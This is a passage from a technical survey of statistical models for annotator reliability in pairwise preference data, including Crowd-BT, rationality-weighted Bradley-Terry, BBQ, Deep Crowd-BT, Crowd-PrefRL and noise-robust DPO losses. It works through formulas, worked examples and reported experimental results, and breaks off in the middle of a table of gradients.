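Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which mixes the Bradley-Terry probability with its reverse:

P(annotator k prefers i to j) = ηk × σ(si − sj) + (1 − ηk) × σ(sj − si).

Here si is the score of item i, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, and ηk is the annotator's reliability. The model describes an annotator who forms a judgement according to the Bradley-Terry model, then reports the opposite with probability 1 − ηk. At ηk = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At ηk = 0.5 each label is equally likely to favour either item, whatever their scores, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the ranking. At ηk = 0 each label counts as a vote for the other item.

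An annotator with reliability η = 0.8 picks the higher-scored item less than 80% of the time, because the judgement they report or reverse is itself random and, on close pairs, often favours the lower-scored item.

The other main construction multiplies the score difference by a personal rationality parameter βk:

P(annotator k prefers i to j) = σ(βk × (si − sj)).

A value of 1 again gives the Bradley-Terry model, 0 gives random choices and a negative value gives reversed preferences. The two constructions can look identical on moderately close pairs and very different on easy ones:

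| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, reliability 0.8 | Rationality 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.789 | 0.881 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.799 | 0.953 |

Crowd-BT describes careless annotators, who misread the instructions or click the wrong button equally often however obvious the answer is. The rationality model describes poor discriminators, who miss small differences in quality but notice large ones. Distinguishing the two in practice requires easy comparisons. On 50 pairs with a quality gap of 6, a careless annotator who errs a fifth of the time makes ten errors on average, and a poor discriminator makes two or three. If every pair had a gap of 2, separating the two reliably would take over 100,000 labels.

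The choice of model also affects how much a single mistaken label can distort the fit. Suppose a normally careful annotator misclicks on a pair whose scores differ by 10. With a rationality of 1, that label has a probability of 0.00005, so the fit will lower the annotator's rationality or move the scores closer together to make the label more probable. In Crowd-BT with η = 0.95, the same label has a probability of 0.05, and the scores hardly change.

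### Fitting Crowd-BT

Chen and colleagues fit the scores and reliabilities by maximum likelihood. They alternate between improving the scores with a standard gradient-based optimiser while the reliabilities are fixed, and improving each reliability within the range from 0 to 1 while the scores are fixed. The likelihood can have several local maxima, so the starting point matters. They recommend starting everyone at η = 1 and fitting the scores first, which is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If bad annotators may outnumber good ones, they suggest starting each person at their accuracy on a few gold items. If no expert is available, they would treat a pair as gold if more than ten annotators had labelled it and at least 90% agreed.

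An item that has won all its comparisons would get an infinite score, because raising the score always makes the wins more probable. The same happens to any group of items that has never lost to the rest. Crowd-BT prevents this by adding an imaginary item that every real item has beaten once and lost to once, as judged by a perfect annotator. A parameter λ sets the weight of these imaginary comparisons. In the paper's experiments, Crowd-BT beat the baseline for values of λ from 0.1 to 10.

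In reported tests on simulated data and real comparisons, modelling annotator quality improved the rankings. The method also uses the model to choose which pair to label next and whom to ask. It balances labelling pairs with a confident answer, which helps test annotators, against labelling uncertain pairs, which helps the ranking most. It reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labelling cost, though that saving partly depends on how much repetition the full dataset contained.

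### Making EM work for the rationality model

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the rationality model with EM. The difficulty is that the logistic function of β times a score gap has no simple formula for its best-fitting values. They use a device called Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which rewrites the logistic function as an average over a hidden variable ω:

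σ(x) = ½ × exp(x / 2) × average of exp(−ωx² / 2).

If ω were known, the logarithm of a label's probability would be x/2 − ωx²/2 plus a constant. This is a parabola in x, so its maximum is easy to find.

For each label, let d be the score of the chosen item minus the score of the rejected one, and let x = βd. The E-step replaces ω with its expected value, κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x), or 1/4 when x is 0. The M-step keeps these values fixed and updates each annotator's rationality:

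β = Σd / (2 × Σκd²),

where the sums run over that annotator's labels. It then finds the scores by solving a system of linear equations and repeats both updates several times before the next E-step.

Suppose an annotator labels ten pairs, each with a score gap of 2, and chooses the higher-scored item in eight. The sum of d is 8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12. Starting from β = 0.8, every κ is 0.2075, so the new β is 12 / (2 × 10 × 0.2075 × 4), or 0.72. If the scores stay fixed, further rounds bring β to 0.69, where the model predicts eight such choices out of ten.

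The software also adds a prior centred on β = 0, which lowers this annotator's estimate to 0.60. The prior prevents extreme values, but β = 0 corresponds to random guessing, so a new annotator with few labels starts with almost no influence. The hierarchical models in the previous section would instead treat that annotator as roughly average.

The likelihood depends only on the product of an annotator's rationality β and the score gap, so doubling all the scores and halving every β leaves it unchanged. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by giving the scores an average of 0 and a root-mean-square of 1. An annotator's β can therefore be compared with those of other annotators in the same dataset, but not across datasets. Changing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the likelihood unchanged, and a later section discusses this ambiguity.

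Shejole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any local solution of an M-step is close to the best one. Their proof treats the products of every β and every score as a rank-one matrix that the comparisons partly reveal. But it requires a number of comparisons at least proportional to the number of annotators times the number of items, and their larger dataset has about 150 times fewer than that product. It also assumes scores between −0.1 and 0.1, where even the best item beats the worst only 55% of the time. The proof therefore offers little assurance for ordinary datasets, and the experiments are better evidence.

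### How much the models improve rankings

Those experiments used two real datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 annotators judged which of two people looked older, making 250,249 comparisons across 9,150 photographs with known ages. In Passage, 624 annotators judged which of two texts was harder to read, making 11,763 comparisons across 472 texts with known grade levels. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the fitted scores put in the correct order.

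The baselines included ordinary Bradley-Terry and RankCentrality, which ranks items using a random walk through the comparisons. BARP models each annotator's bias towards groups of items, and FactorBT models habits such as choosing the left side. HBTL, a 2020 method by Jin and colleagues, uses the same rationality formula but fits it by gradient steps. HTCV differs from HBTL only in using the normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic function.

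| Method | FaceAge accuracy | FaceAge running time | Passage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankCentrality | 78.04% | 0.07 s | 65.22% |
| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 s | 68.04% |
| BARP | 79.08% | 51 s | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 169 s | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 s | 70.02% |
| HTCV | 79.17% | 41 s | 69.30% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 83 s | 69.53% |
| Pólya-Gamma EM | 79.21% | 6.6 s | 69.59% |

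On FaceAge, modelling reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed annotators who failed gold items with large age gaps, so most careless annotators were probably gone. Gains on Passage were larger, at up to two points, and Crowd-BT performed best there. The new method's advantage over HBTL is speed, as expected, since both fit the same formula.

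The methods differed much more when Shejole and colleagues added fake annotators to FaceAge, up to 44.4% of the total. Some chose at random, some always chose one side, some reversed the correct answer, and a final test mixed the three types equally. The three rationality-based methods deteriorated least, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Bradley-Terry, BARP and RankCentrality deteriorated substantially. Reversed answers are particularly harmful to a model that gives every annotator equal weight. At the highest level there were four fake annotators for every five real ones, so if everyone were equally accurate, reversed labels would cancel four fifths of the signal from the real annotators.

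In simulations, whether the extra parameters were worthwhile depended on the annotators' rationalities and the amount of data. When rationalities were spread evenly between −1 and 1, methods that ignored reliability did badly however many comparisons they had. This test strongly favours reliability models, because half the annotators had reversed preferences and largely cancelled out the others. When rationalities lay between 0 and 1, ordinary Bradley-Terry and RankCentrality beat the reliability models on sparse data, such as a dataset of 2,000 comparisons from 500 annotators, or four each.

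*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when annotators differ in precision, which is the rationality parameter restricted to positive values, modelling the differences gives strictly more efficient score estimates than assuming everyone is the same. But the theorem applies as the data grow without limit, and it assumes that the model is correct. With four labels per person, errors in the estimated rationalities can harm the score estimates more than the better weighting helps them.

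The FaceAge and Passage results all measure how well a method ranks items. A method can rank items well even if many of its individual reliability estimates are poor, so these results alone don't justify dismissing an annotator for a low β.

### A Bayesian version without reversed annotators

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model called BBQ. With probability q, an annotator judges as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and otherwise they flip a fair coin:

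P(annotator prefers i to j) = q × σ(si − sj) + (1 − q) × ½.

BBQ's model is Crowd-BT with q = 2η − 1, so a reliability of 0.8 corresponds to q = 0.6. Since q cannot be negative, BBQ can ignore an annotator but never reverse their answers. This is often safer with little data, because a random clicker with 36 labels has about a 43% chance of agreeing with the correct ranking less than half the time, and reversing their answers would treat random clicks as evidence.

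The E-step calculates how likely each label is to reflect a real judgement. If an annotator has q = 0.6 and the two items' scores differ by 2, this probability is 73% when the annotator chose the higher-scored item and 26% when they chose the other. The M-step adds ten imaginary labels, nine of them real judgements, and then sets q to the average probability. The item scores also have a prior, and every update has a simple formula.

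The models differed most on IHQ, a dataset in which 112 annotators each made about 36 comparisons between the outputs of 28 image-compression methods. Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the annotators and checked how often each model ranked the correct method first. BBQ did so 99% of the time, compared with 75% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without annotator quality and 85% for a simplified version of Crowd-BT. But all three models agreed with the full reference ranking almost equally well.

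The prior on item scores explains part of that gap. In a separate check, a much stronger prior raised the success rate of the model without annotator quality from 77% to 99.5%, though it made the full ranking slightly worse. Screening annotators mattered more than modelling their quality. With labels from the 50 annotators who had passed tests of eyesight and display quality, even the model without annotator quality found the best method 99% of the time. With labels from the other 62, who gave about as many in total, BBQ found it 61% of the time and the model without annotator quality 24%. Two of the researchers disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and funded the IHQ study.

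With few annotators or few comparisons per annotator, BBQ did about as well as the version without annotator quality. Its advantage grew as either number increased.

### Difficulty as a separate parameter

In score-based models, a pair is difficult when the two items' scores are close. GLAD gives each question its own difficulty, so it can represent difficulty even when no item appears in more than one question. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced it in *Whose Vote Should Count More* for sorting images into two categories. An annotator is right with probability σ(α × b), where α is the annotator's ability and b is how easy the question is. If the question is a comparison and b is the size of the score gap, the model becomes the rationality model with α as β.

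GLAD uses EM to estimate abilities, difficulties and true answers together. In a simulation, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy enough for everyone to get right. On the hard images, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid-Skene approach and 11.2% for majority vote. The GLAD paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but majority vote would be almost perfect with that ratio. The reported error rates fit a ratio of 1 to 25 much better.

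The Dawid-Skene model does worse here because it averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard images. Bad annotators are right 77% of the time overall and good ones 97.5%, so under log-odds weights a good annotator's vote counts as much as three bad annotators' votes, when on the hard images it should count as much as 18.

GLAD also outperformed majority vote on real labels. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and Whitehill and colleagues compared the inferred answers with those of two certified experts. GLAD agreed with the experts on 78% of photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Each photograph had about 22 labels, whereas preference datasets often have three or four per pair. With three labels, a two-to-one split could mean that the pair is hard or that one annotator is careless, and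 a separate difficulty parameter would mostly fit noise. When items recur across pairs, the gap between two items' scores can be used to estimate difficulty with far fewer labels per pair.

### Ties and a favourite side

A tie is useful evidence that two items are close, though developers often discard ties. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model keeps them by adding a threshold c. Item i wins with probability σ(d − c), where d is its score minus the other item's. It loses with probability σ(−d − c), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With c = 0.5, two equal items tie 24% of the time and items with a gap of 2 tie 11% of the time. The same threshold works with a rationality parameter or a Crowd-BT mixture. A shared threshold adds only one unknown, but some annotators call ties far more readily than others, and modeling that difference requires a separate threshold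 for each annotator.

Some annotators favour the item on the left of the screen only when they can't decide. A developer can model this by adding an annotator-specific constant to the score difference when item i is on the left and subtracting it when item i is on the right. A constant of 0.5 makes an annotator choose the left item 62% of the time when the two are equal, but has little effect when one is much better. Other annotators click left without reading, and a mixture model describes them better.

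*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) takes the first approach in a linear model. It assumes that most people's constants are zero and flags annotators so that only about 10% of the flags are expected to be false. In a simulation with 50 biased annotators among 150, the method found at least 48 of them on average. In real comparisons of people's ages, it flagged 17 annotators. One had an obvious bias, having chosen the left side 63 times out of 63. Another had chosen left 32 times and right 48 times. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, so the click counts alone would not justify the flag. To control false flags, the method needs at least twice as many comparisons as annotators, plus one for each item. Meeting this minimum doesn't ensure that the estimate of each person's bias is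 accurate.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) presents FactorBT, a mixture model in which each annotator judges the items with some personal probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features, such as position or background design. Crowd-BT would estimate a reliability near 0.5 for someone who always chooses left, and so give their labels almost no weight. That is harmless for people who never read the items, but it wastes the good labels of those who are only sometimes biased. On the reading-difficulty data, FactorBT was the only method tested whose accuracy stayed stable as the researchers added annotators who always chose the first text.

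FactorBT isn't always a better choice than Crowd-BT. In one study, Crowd-BT was more stable when two kinds of biased annotators were added to comparisons of search results, some favouring the left side and others one search engine's design. FactorBT had the best accuracy on the original reading-difficulty data in that study, while Shejole and colleagues found Crowd-BT slightly ahead. Randomising which item appears on the left prevents annotators' preference for one side from systematically favouring any item, and adds no parameters to the model.

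### What each parameter costs in data

The reading-difficulty data show how quickly the number of unknowns grows. In the version Bugakova and colleagues describe, 624 annotators gave 13,856 answers, some of them "cannot decide", on 1,424 pairs drawn from 490 texts.

| Model | Unknowns | Answers per unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 489 | 28 |
| Scores and one reliability per annotator | 1,113 | 12 |
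| The same, with a shared tie threshold | 1,114 | 12 |
| Scores, reliabilities and one side habit per annotator | 1,737 | 8 |
| Scores, reliabilities and one difficulty per pair | 2,537 | 5 |

These averages understate the problem for annotator parameters, because estimates of a person's reliability or habit of favoring one side depend mainly on that person's own labels. The average annotator gave 22 answers, and nobody gave more than 40. In a simulation with about 40 labels per person, FactorBT's skill estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, but the estimates of its two bias parameters correlated at only 0.50 and 0.47. A developer with this much data could use the skill estimates to weight labels, but should be cautious about concluding that any one annotator has a particular bias.

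The precision of a reliability estimate depends on both the number of comparisons and the gap between the two items' scores in each one. Suppose an annotator with a Crowd-BT reliability of 0.8 has labelled 40 pairs, and the item scores are already known. If every pair has a gap of 6, the standard error of the estimated reliability is about 0.06. With a gap of 2 it is 0.09, and with a gap of 0.5 it is 0.32, which is too large to distinguish a good annotator from a random one. It would take about 1,000 pairs with a gap of 0.5 to match the precision of 40 pairs with a gap of 6. Developers who only collect labels on the closest pairs, because those are the most useful for ranking, therefore learn very little about which annotators are careless.

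## Learning a reward function from crowd labels

When each item appears in only one or two comparisons, developers use a reward network to score items from their content, such as the text of a reply or the states and actions in a clip of behaviour. Because the same network scores every item, labels on one pair can affect the scores of items in other pairs. If annotators repeatedly prefer clips in which a walking robot stays upright, the network will give a new upright clip a high score. An annotator who prefers a clip of a fallen robot will then look unreliable, even on a pair that nobody else has labelled.

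Developers can account for annotators' reliability in two ways. They can first combine the labels on each pair, for instance by a weighted vote, and train the reward network on the combined labels. Or they can use the raw labels to estimate each annotator's reliability and train the network at the same time.

### The cost of pooling first

Pooling labels first is simpler. The developer can inspect the pooled labels before using them, and any reward-learning method will accept them. But pooling requires several labels on each pair, and repeating labels is an inefficient way to reduce noise. Suppose every annotator is right 70% of the time and errors are random. An error rate of e multiplies the signal in a label by 1 − 2e, which is 0.4 for one annotator. A majority of three annotators is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.568. The value of a label grows roughly with the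 square of this factor, so one pooled label is worth about (0.568 / 0.4)² ≈ 2 single labels but takes three to produce. When new pairs are easy to generate, as clips of a simulated robot are, the network should learn more from the same number of labels if each label goes to a different pair.

A majority vote also discards how close the vote was, so a 6–4 split and a unanimous ten become identical training examples. Training on all ten raw labels avoids this, because the loss is then lowest when the predicted probability equals the vote share. The Dawid-Skene model's probability for each answer can also serve as the training target, but it measures confidence that one item is better, while the Bradley-Terry loss uses it to set how much better the item is. If one annotator with 90% accuracy labels a pair, the target is 0.9 and the implied score gap is 2.2. If two more annotators with 60% accuracy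 agree, the gap rises to 3.0, although the items haven't changed.

Joint estimation can use pairs with a single label, because the reward network's predictions serve as a second label for every pair. Suppose the network is right on 70% of pairs, an annotator is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 66% of pairs, and anyone who knew the network's accuracy could calculate the annotator's from that agreement rate. But the network is trained on the annotators' labels, so its mistakes are correlated with theirs. An annotator who supplied a tenth of the labels will agree with the network partly because it was trained to reproduce those labels.

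### Deep Crowd-BT

*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) introduces Deep Crowd-BT, a joint method for batch reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting itself. The recordings contain no rewards, so annotators compare short clips, and a network learns a reward for every step from these comparisons. A clip's score is the average reward of its steps, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two clips into a probability p that the first is better.

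Crowd-BT would combine p with one fixed reliability per annotator. Zhang and Kashima consider this too rigid, because it ignores what other people said about the same pair and how hard the pair is. Their model gives each label i its own reliability αi:

P(label i prefers the first clip) = αi × pi + (1 − αi) × (1 − pi).

A second network computes αi from three inputs. The first is a learned vector that represents the annotator. The second is the other annotators' labels on the same pair, which the model sorts into three groups: first clip better, tie, and second clip better. The model averages the annotators' vectors within each group and concatenates the three averages, using zeros for an empty group. The third input is pi, the reward network's current estimate, which indicates how close the two clips are. The annotator's own label is not an input, so αi is in effect a forecast of how reliable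 this person will be on this pair.

Training minimises the average of

−[yi × log P + (1 − yi) × log(1 − P)],

where P is the probability above and yi is 1 if the annotator preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and 0.5 for a tie. Since only score differences affect P, nothing in this loss stops all the scores from drifting upwards together, and in early experiments the reward network tended to produce large values. Zhang and Kashima therefore add a penalty that is lowest when a clip's score is zero. It works in the same way as the imaginary item in Crowd-BT. They also penalise large network weights.

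The method starts with an initialisation phase that fits the reward network as though every label were correct. This phase also trains the reliability network to output 0.99 for every label, without letting that target affect the rewards. The initial phase is necessary because agreement with an untrained reward network would not be evidence of an annotator's reliability. Training then alternates. The reward network takes several gradient steps while the reliability network and the annotator vectors stay fixed, and then those take several steps while the rewards stay fixed.

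### How a flexible reliability can hide a wrong reward

When a label contradicts the reward network, either the annotator or the network may be wrong. Suppose an annotator correctly prefers clip A, but the network gives A only a 10% chance of being better because it has not yet learned to reward what A shows. With a reliability of 0.99, the model gives this label a probability of 11%, and the loss pushes A's score up strongly. Lowering the reliability to 0.1 raises the label's probability to 82% without any change in the reward, and the loss then pushes A's score slightly down.

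Crowd-BT is fairly well protected against this mistake because it fits one reliability to all of an annotator's labels. If the annotator has given 19 other labels, and the network agrees with each at 90% confidence, lowering the reliability to 0.1 would cut the probability of each of those labels from 89% to 18%. Correcting the reward fits the labels much better. Deep Crowd-BT can lower the reliability of the disputed label alone if its inputs distinguish that label from the others, which might happen if the value of p or the set of other votes is unusual. The risk is greatest for behaviour that appears in few pairs, where the reward network is most likely to be wrong and has the fewest other labels to correct it.

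Ties are also ambiguous, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.5, which happens when either the two clips have equal scores or αi is 0.5. A correct tie can therefore lower the annotator's estimated reliability instead of bringing the two scores together.

The opposite failure is also possible. During initialisation, the reward network learns from wrong labels as well as right ones, and a large network trained for long enough can memorise the wrong ones, which makes every annotator appear reliable. The developer therefore has to choose the length of initialisation carefully.

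Zhang and Kashima describe their reliability network as a fully connected layer with a sigmoid output, which may limit how complicated a pattern it can fit. But the annotator vectors add many parameters. With 2,500 annotators and, say, ten numbers per vector, the model would learn 25,000 numbers for the annotators alone.

Joint training can misjudge reliability even when it learns only one number per annotator. *REALM* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models on noisy annotations, learns one expertise value for each person. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, its estimates for annotators with a true expertise of 0.9 ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. On PIQA, where each question has two possible answers, it estimated the reliable annotator's expertise at only 0.28, although it still ranked the annotators correctly. The paper attributes the low estimate to the two parts of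 its model being hardest to tell apart when there are only two options. Most preference data also has only two options.

To check whether a joint model has learned anything about individual annotators, a developer can shuffle their identities and retrain the model. If it predicts held-out labels just as well as before, its reliability estimates depend little on who gave the labels.

### The Atari test

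Zhang and Kashima tested Deep Crowd-BT on recordings of four Atari games, sampling 50,000 clips of 30 steps from each. They simulated 2,500 annotators, who each labelled at most 20 pairs, and each pair had labels from at most ten annotators. Each annotator had a fixed accuracy drawn from a Beta(7, 3) distribution, so the average accuracy was 70% and about 9% of annotators were right less than half the time. Mistaken annotators were equally likely to give either of the two wrong answers, so many mistakes were false ties.

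Zhang and Kashima compared Deep Crowd-BT with two plain Bradley-Terry models, one trained on all the raw labels and the other on majority votes. For each method, they used the learned reward to fill in the missing rewards in the recordings, trained the same type of agent on the result, and measured the agent's score in the game. They repeated the experiment three times per game with different clips.

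Deep Crowd-BT had the best final performance on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, majority vote nearly matched it by the end of training but improved more slowly. The plain Bradley-Terry model matched Deep Crowd-BT's final score only on BeamRider.

The simulation's conditions favored majority vote. With ten labels per pair, an average accuracy of 70% and errors split evenly between two wrong answers, the most common label is right about 97% of the time. With three labels, it would be right only about 82% of the time, leaving a reliability model more room for improvement. Each annotator also gave only 20 labels, which limited how precisely any model could estimate their accuracy. Even if the correct answers were known, the estimate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, while the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 14 points.

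In an ablation study on two of the games, Zhang and Kashima removed parts of the model. On Breakout, removing the other annotators' labels lowered performance. Removing the reward estimate as well, which leaves ordinary Crowd-BT with a neural reward, raised performance to slightly above that of the full model. Zhang and Kashima suggest that the simpler model may have overfitted less. Each simulated annotator also had the same accuracy on every pair, so reliability depended only on the annotator's identity and the two extra inputs gave no further information about it, which may also explain the result.

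That explanation does not fit Seaquest, where removing the other annotators' labels made little difference but removing the reward estimate as well hurt performance significantly. With only three repeats per game, it is hard to know how much of either result is chance. The case for the extra inputs would be stronger if they had helped with annotators whose accuracy varied from pair to pair. These results are all game scores, which do not test whether the estimated reliabilities were right. For a first attempt at joint estimation, one reliability per annotator seems the better choice.

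### Crowd-PrefRL

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) pool the labels before using them to train a reward network. As the agent acts, it regularly sends new pairs of clips to a crowd, updates its reward network on the pooled labels, and trains on the new rewards. Every annotator labels every pair, which suits the spectral methods described earlier.

Crowd-PrefRL weights annotators' votes using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of their labels. If annotators make independent errors, an annotator with accuracy p should get a weight roughly proportional to 2p − 1. An 85% accurate annotator then gets 3.5 times the weight of a 60% accurate one, whereas the ideal log-odds weights would make it 4.3 times. An annotator who mostly disagrees with the rest gets a negative weight. The calculation takes a few lines of code and has no settings to tune.

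Chhan and colleagues simulated annotators with the rationality model, adding up to a 20% chance of accidental error. Most annotators had error rates between 15% and 40%, similar to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. For a simulated walking robot, they generated 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 annotators. The weighted vote was more accurate than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It was also more accurate than the best individual annotator in nearly all the crowds.

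The advantage of weighted voting over majority vote grew with the spread of error rates within a crowd. If seven independent annotators are each right 73% of the time, their majority vote is right 91% of the time, which no other weighting can improve. If three of them are right 90% of the time and the other four 60%, the average is still 73%, but majority vote is right 92% of the time and the best weighted vote 97%. A developer who has already removed the weakest annotators should therefore expect a smaller gain from weighting.

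Chhan and colleagues tested whether better labels produce better behaviour by training agents on three simulated robot tasks with labels from two crowds of 15. They chose the first crowd because weighting improved its accuracy by about four points. With that crowd, the weighted vote led to higher returns than majority vote on all three tasks and nearly matched training on perfect labels on two. They chose the second crowd because weighting made little difference to its accuracy, and the returns from the two voting methods were also closer.

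Chhan and colleagues believe that small improvements in the labels compound, since a better early reward leads to better behaviour, which the crowd labels in the next round. That is plausible, but the first crowd's gain was near the top of the usual range, so a typical crowd would probably benefit less. The averages also exclude the two best and two worst runs in each set of ten.

Another experiment simulated 15 annotators with different goals. Eleven wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights were generally positive for the majority and near or below zero for the minority, so the pooled vote ignored or reversed the minority's labels. After 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both. Clips that were better for one goal were then usually better for the other, and the weights no longer separated the groups.

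With 150 annotators, 40 of them in the minority, a clustering method used only the weights to find the two groups at the earlier stage. Pooling each group's labels separately then gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority, each measured against that group's own goal. But the weights depended on which clips the annotators were comparing. A developer who estimated reliability only once, early in training, could keep reversing the labels of people who had since come to agree with everyone else. Crowd-PrefRL avoids this by recalculating the weights each time it collects labels.

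The main practical obstacle is the number of labels needed. If errors are random and annotators are right 73% of the time, even a perfectly accurate pooled label is worth fewer than five single labels, but a crowd of 15 uses 15 labels to produce it. Chhan and colleagues compared ways of pooling labels but did not test whether spreading the same number of labels over more pairs would have worked better. They note that public preference datasets typically don't include both annotator identifiers and several labels per pair, so a developer may have to collect new labels to use this approach.

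### Expertise that varies with the question

A single rationality parameter stays the same in every context, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it cannot represent an annotator who judges some subjects better than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let it depend on the pair:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(βk(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the true reward. They mention a summarisation project that trained annotators on different kinds of text, so that some specialised in Reddit posts and others in CNN news articles.

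Daniels-Koch and Freedman specified each annotator's expertise in advance. They simulated four annotators, each with a specialist area in the space of possible pairs, and made each annotator's rationality fall with a pair's distance from the centre of that area. They then compared asking a random annotator about each pair with asking the one with the highest rationality for it. The agent learned either to balance a pole on a cart or to walk. The table gives the average final reward over five runs and its standard deviation.

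| Annotator asked | Pairs chosen | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward networks disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Reward networks disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Clips are similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the expert made a large difference for walking. The improvement in pole balancing is less certain, because results varied widely between runs and the difference is under two standard errors. Choosing similar clips reduces the number of pairs that span two specialist areas, which no annotator can judge well. But the reward network may learn little from similar clips, which could explain why this criterion alone did worse on pole balancing.

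These results show roughly how much a developer could gain from knowing each annotator's expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody can observe expertise directly in real people, and they leave estimating it to future work. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes that each annotator's rationality is known in advance, though it represents rationality as a single number.

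*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) compares known, assumed and estimated reliability. In a small version of Pac-Man, simulated trainers marked an agent's actions as right or wrong, and the agent used their feedback directly without learning a reward function. An agent that assumed its trainers were right 80% of the time did badly when they were right only 60%, 40% or 20% of the time. An agent that estimated their reliability as it learned did well at all three levels. But when the trainers were right 80% of the time, the agent that assumed 80% did better than the one that estimated it. Known reliabilities are therefore worth using, but assuming the wrong value can harm performance more than estimating it does.

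*Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin et al., 2025) estimates context-dependent expertise from the labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) describes how this method works. The method applies to an offline contextual bandit, where an agent learns from stored data to make one choice in each situation. Its model multiplies the difference in reward between two options by βk(s), annotator k's expertise in situation s, and learns the reward network and the expertise together. The method proposed in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* instead learns one rationality parameter per annotator, which can be positive or negative.

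Czempin and colleagues mainly assume that no annotator is adversarial, so βk(s) cannot be negative. As in BBQ, the model can ignore an annotator but not reverse their labels. They also use trusted validation labels to choose which saved version of the model to keep. This offers some protection if the expertise estimates begin to hide errors in the reward, but it requires a developer to already have labels they trust.

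Expertise that varies with context also makes the size of the reward harder to interpret. In the ordinary rationality model, the labels don't determine the overall scale of the scores. If expertise can take any value in each context, each context has its own undetermined scale. The labels may then look the same whether all the annotators are bad at judging medical answers or the medical answers in the data are nearly equal in quality. A developer can still compare annotators within a context. To compare contexts, they could use gold items in each one or assume that expertise changes in a limited way.

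Splitting an annotator's record by topic also leaves much less data for each estimate. If someone who is right about 80% of the time has labelled 40 pairs with known answers, the standard error of their accuracy is about six percentage points. If those labels are spread evenly over five topics, the standard error for each topic is 14 points. Separate estimates are then more accurate than one overall estimate only if the person's true accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of more than about 14 points. When records are this short, partial pooling, which moves each topic's estimate towards the person's overall accuracy, is better than either approach.

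## Weighting labels by reliability when training a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) implies a score for every reply, so the language model itself gives a probability p that the reply the annotator chose is truly better. A developer can check each label against p, much as Deep Crowd-BT checks labels against a reward network. The methods in this section differ mainly in whether they assume the error rate is the same for every label, varies by annotator or varies by pair.

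### One error rate for every label

The simplest corrections assume that each label has the same chance e of being flipped. Label smoothing, which is called cDPO when applied to DPO, minimises

(1 − e) × (−log p) + e × (−log(1 − p)).

A second method, rDPO, changes the sign of the second term and divides the total by 1 − 2e. Its loss, averaged over random label flips, then equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The developer has to supply e in both methods. A third method minimises the negative logarithm of the observed label's probability, written as (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). This is the Crowd-BT formula with the same reliability, 1 − e, for all annotators.

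*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares such losses by their gradients. The table makes the same comparison for e = 0.2. Each entry shows how strongly one label pushes the score gap towards the reply the annotator chose.

| Model's probability p for the chosen reply | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Crowd-BT mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
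| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |

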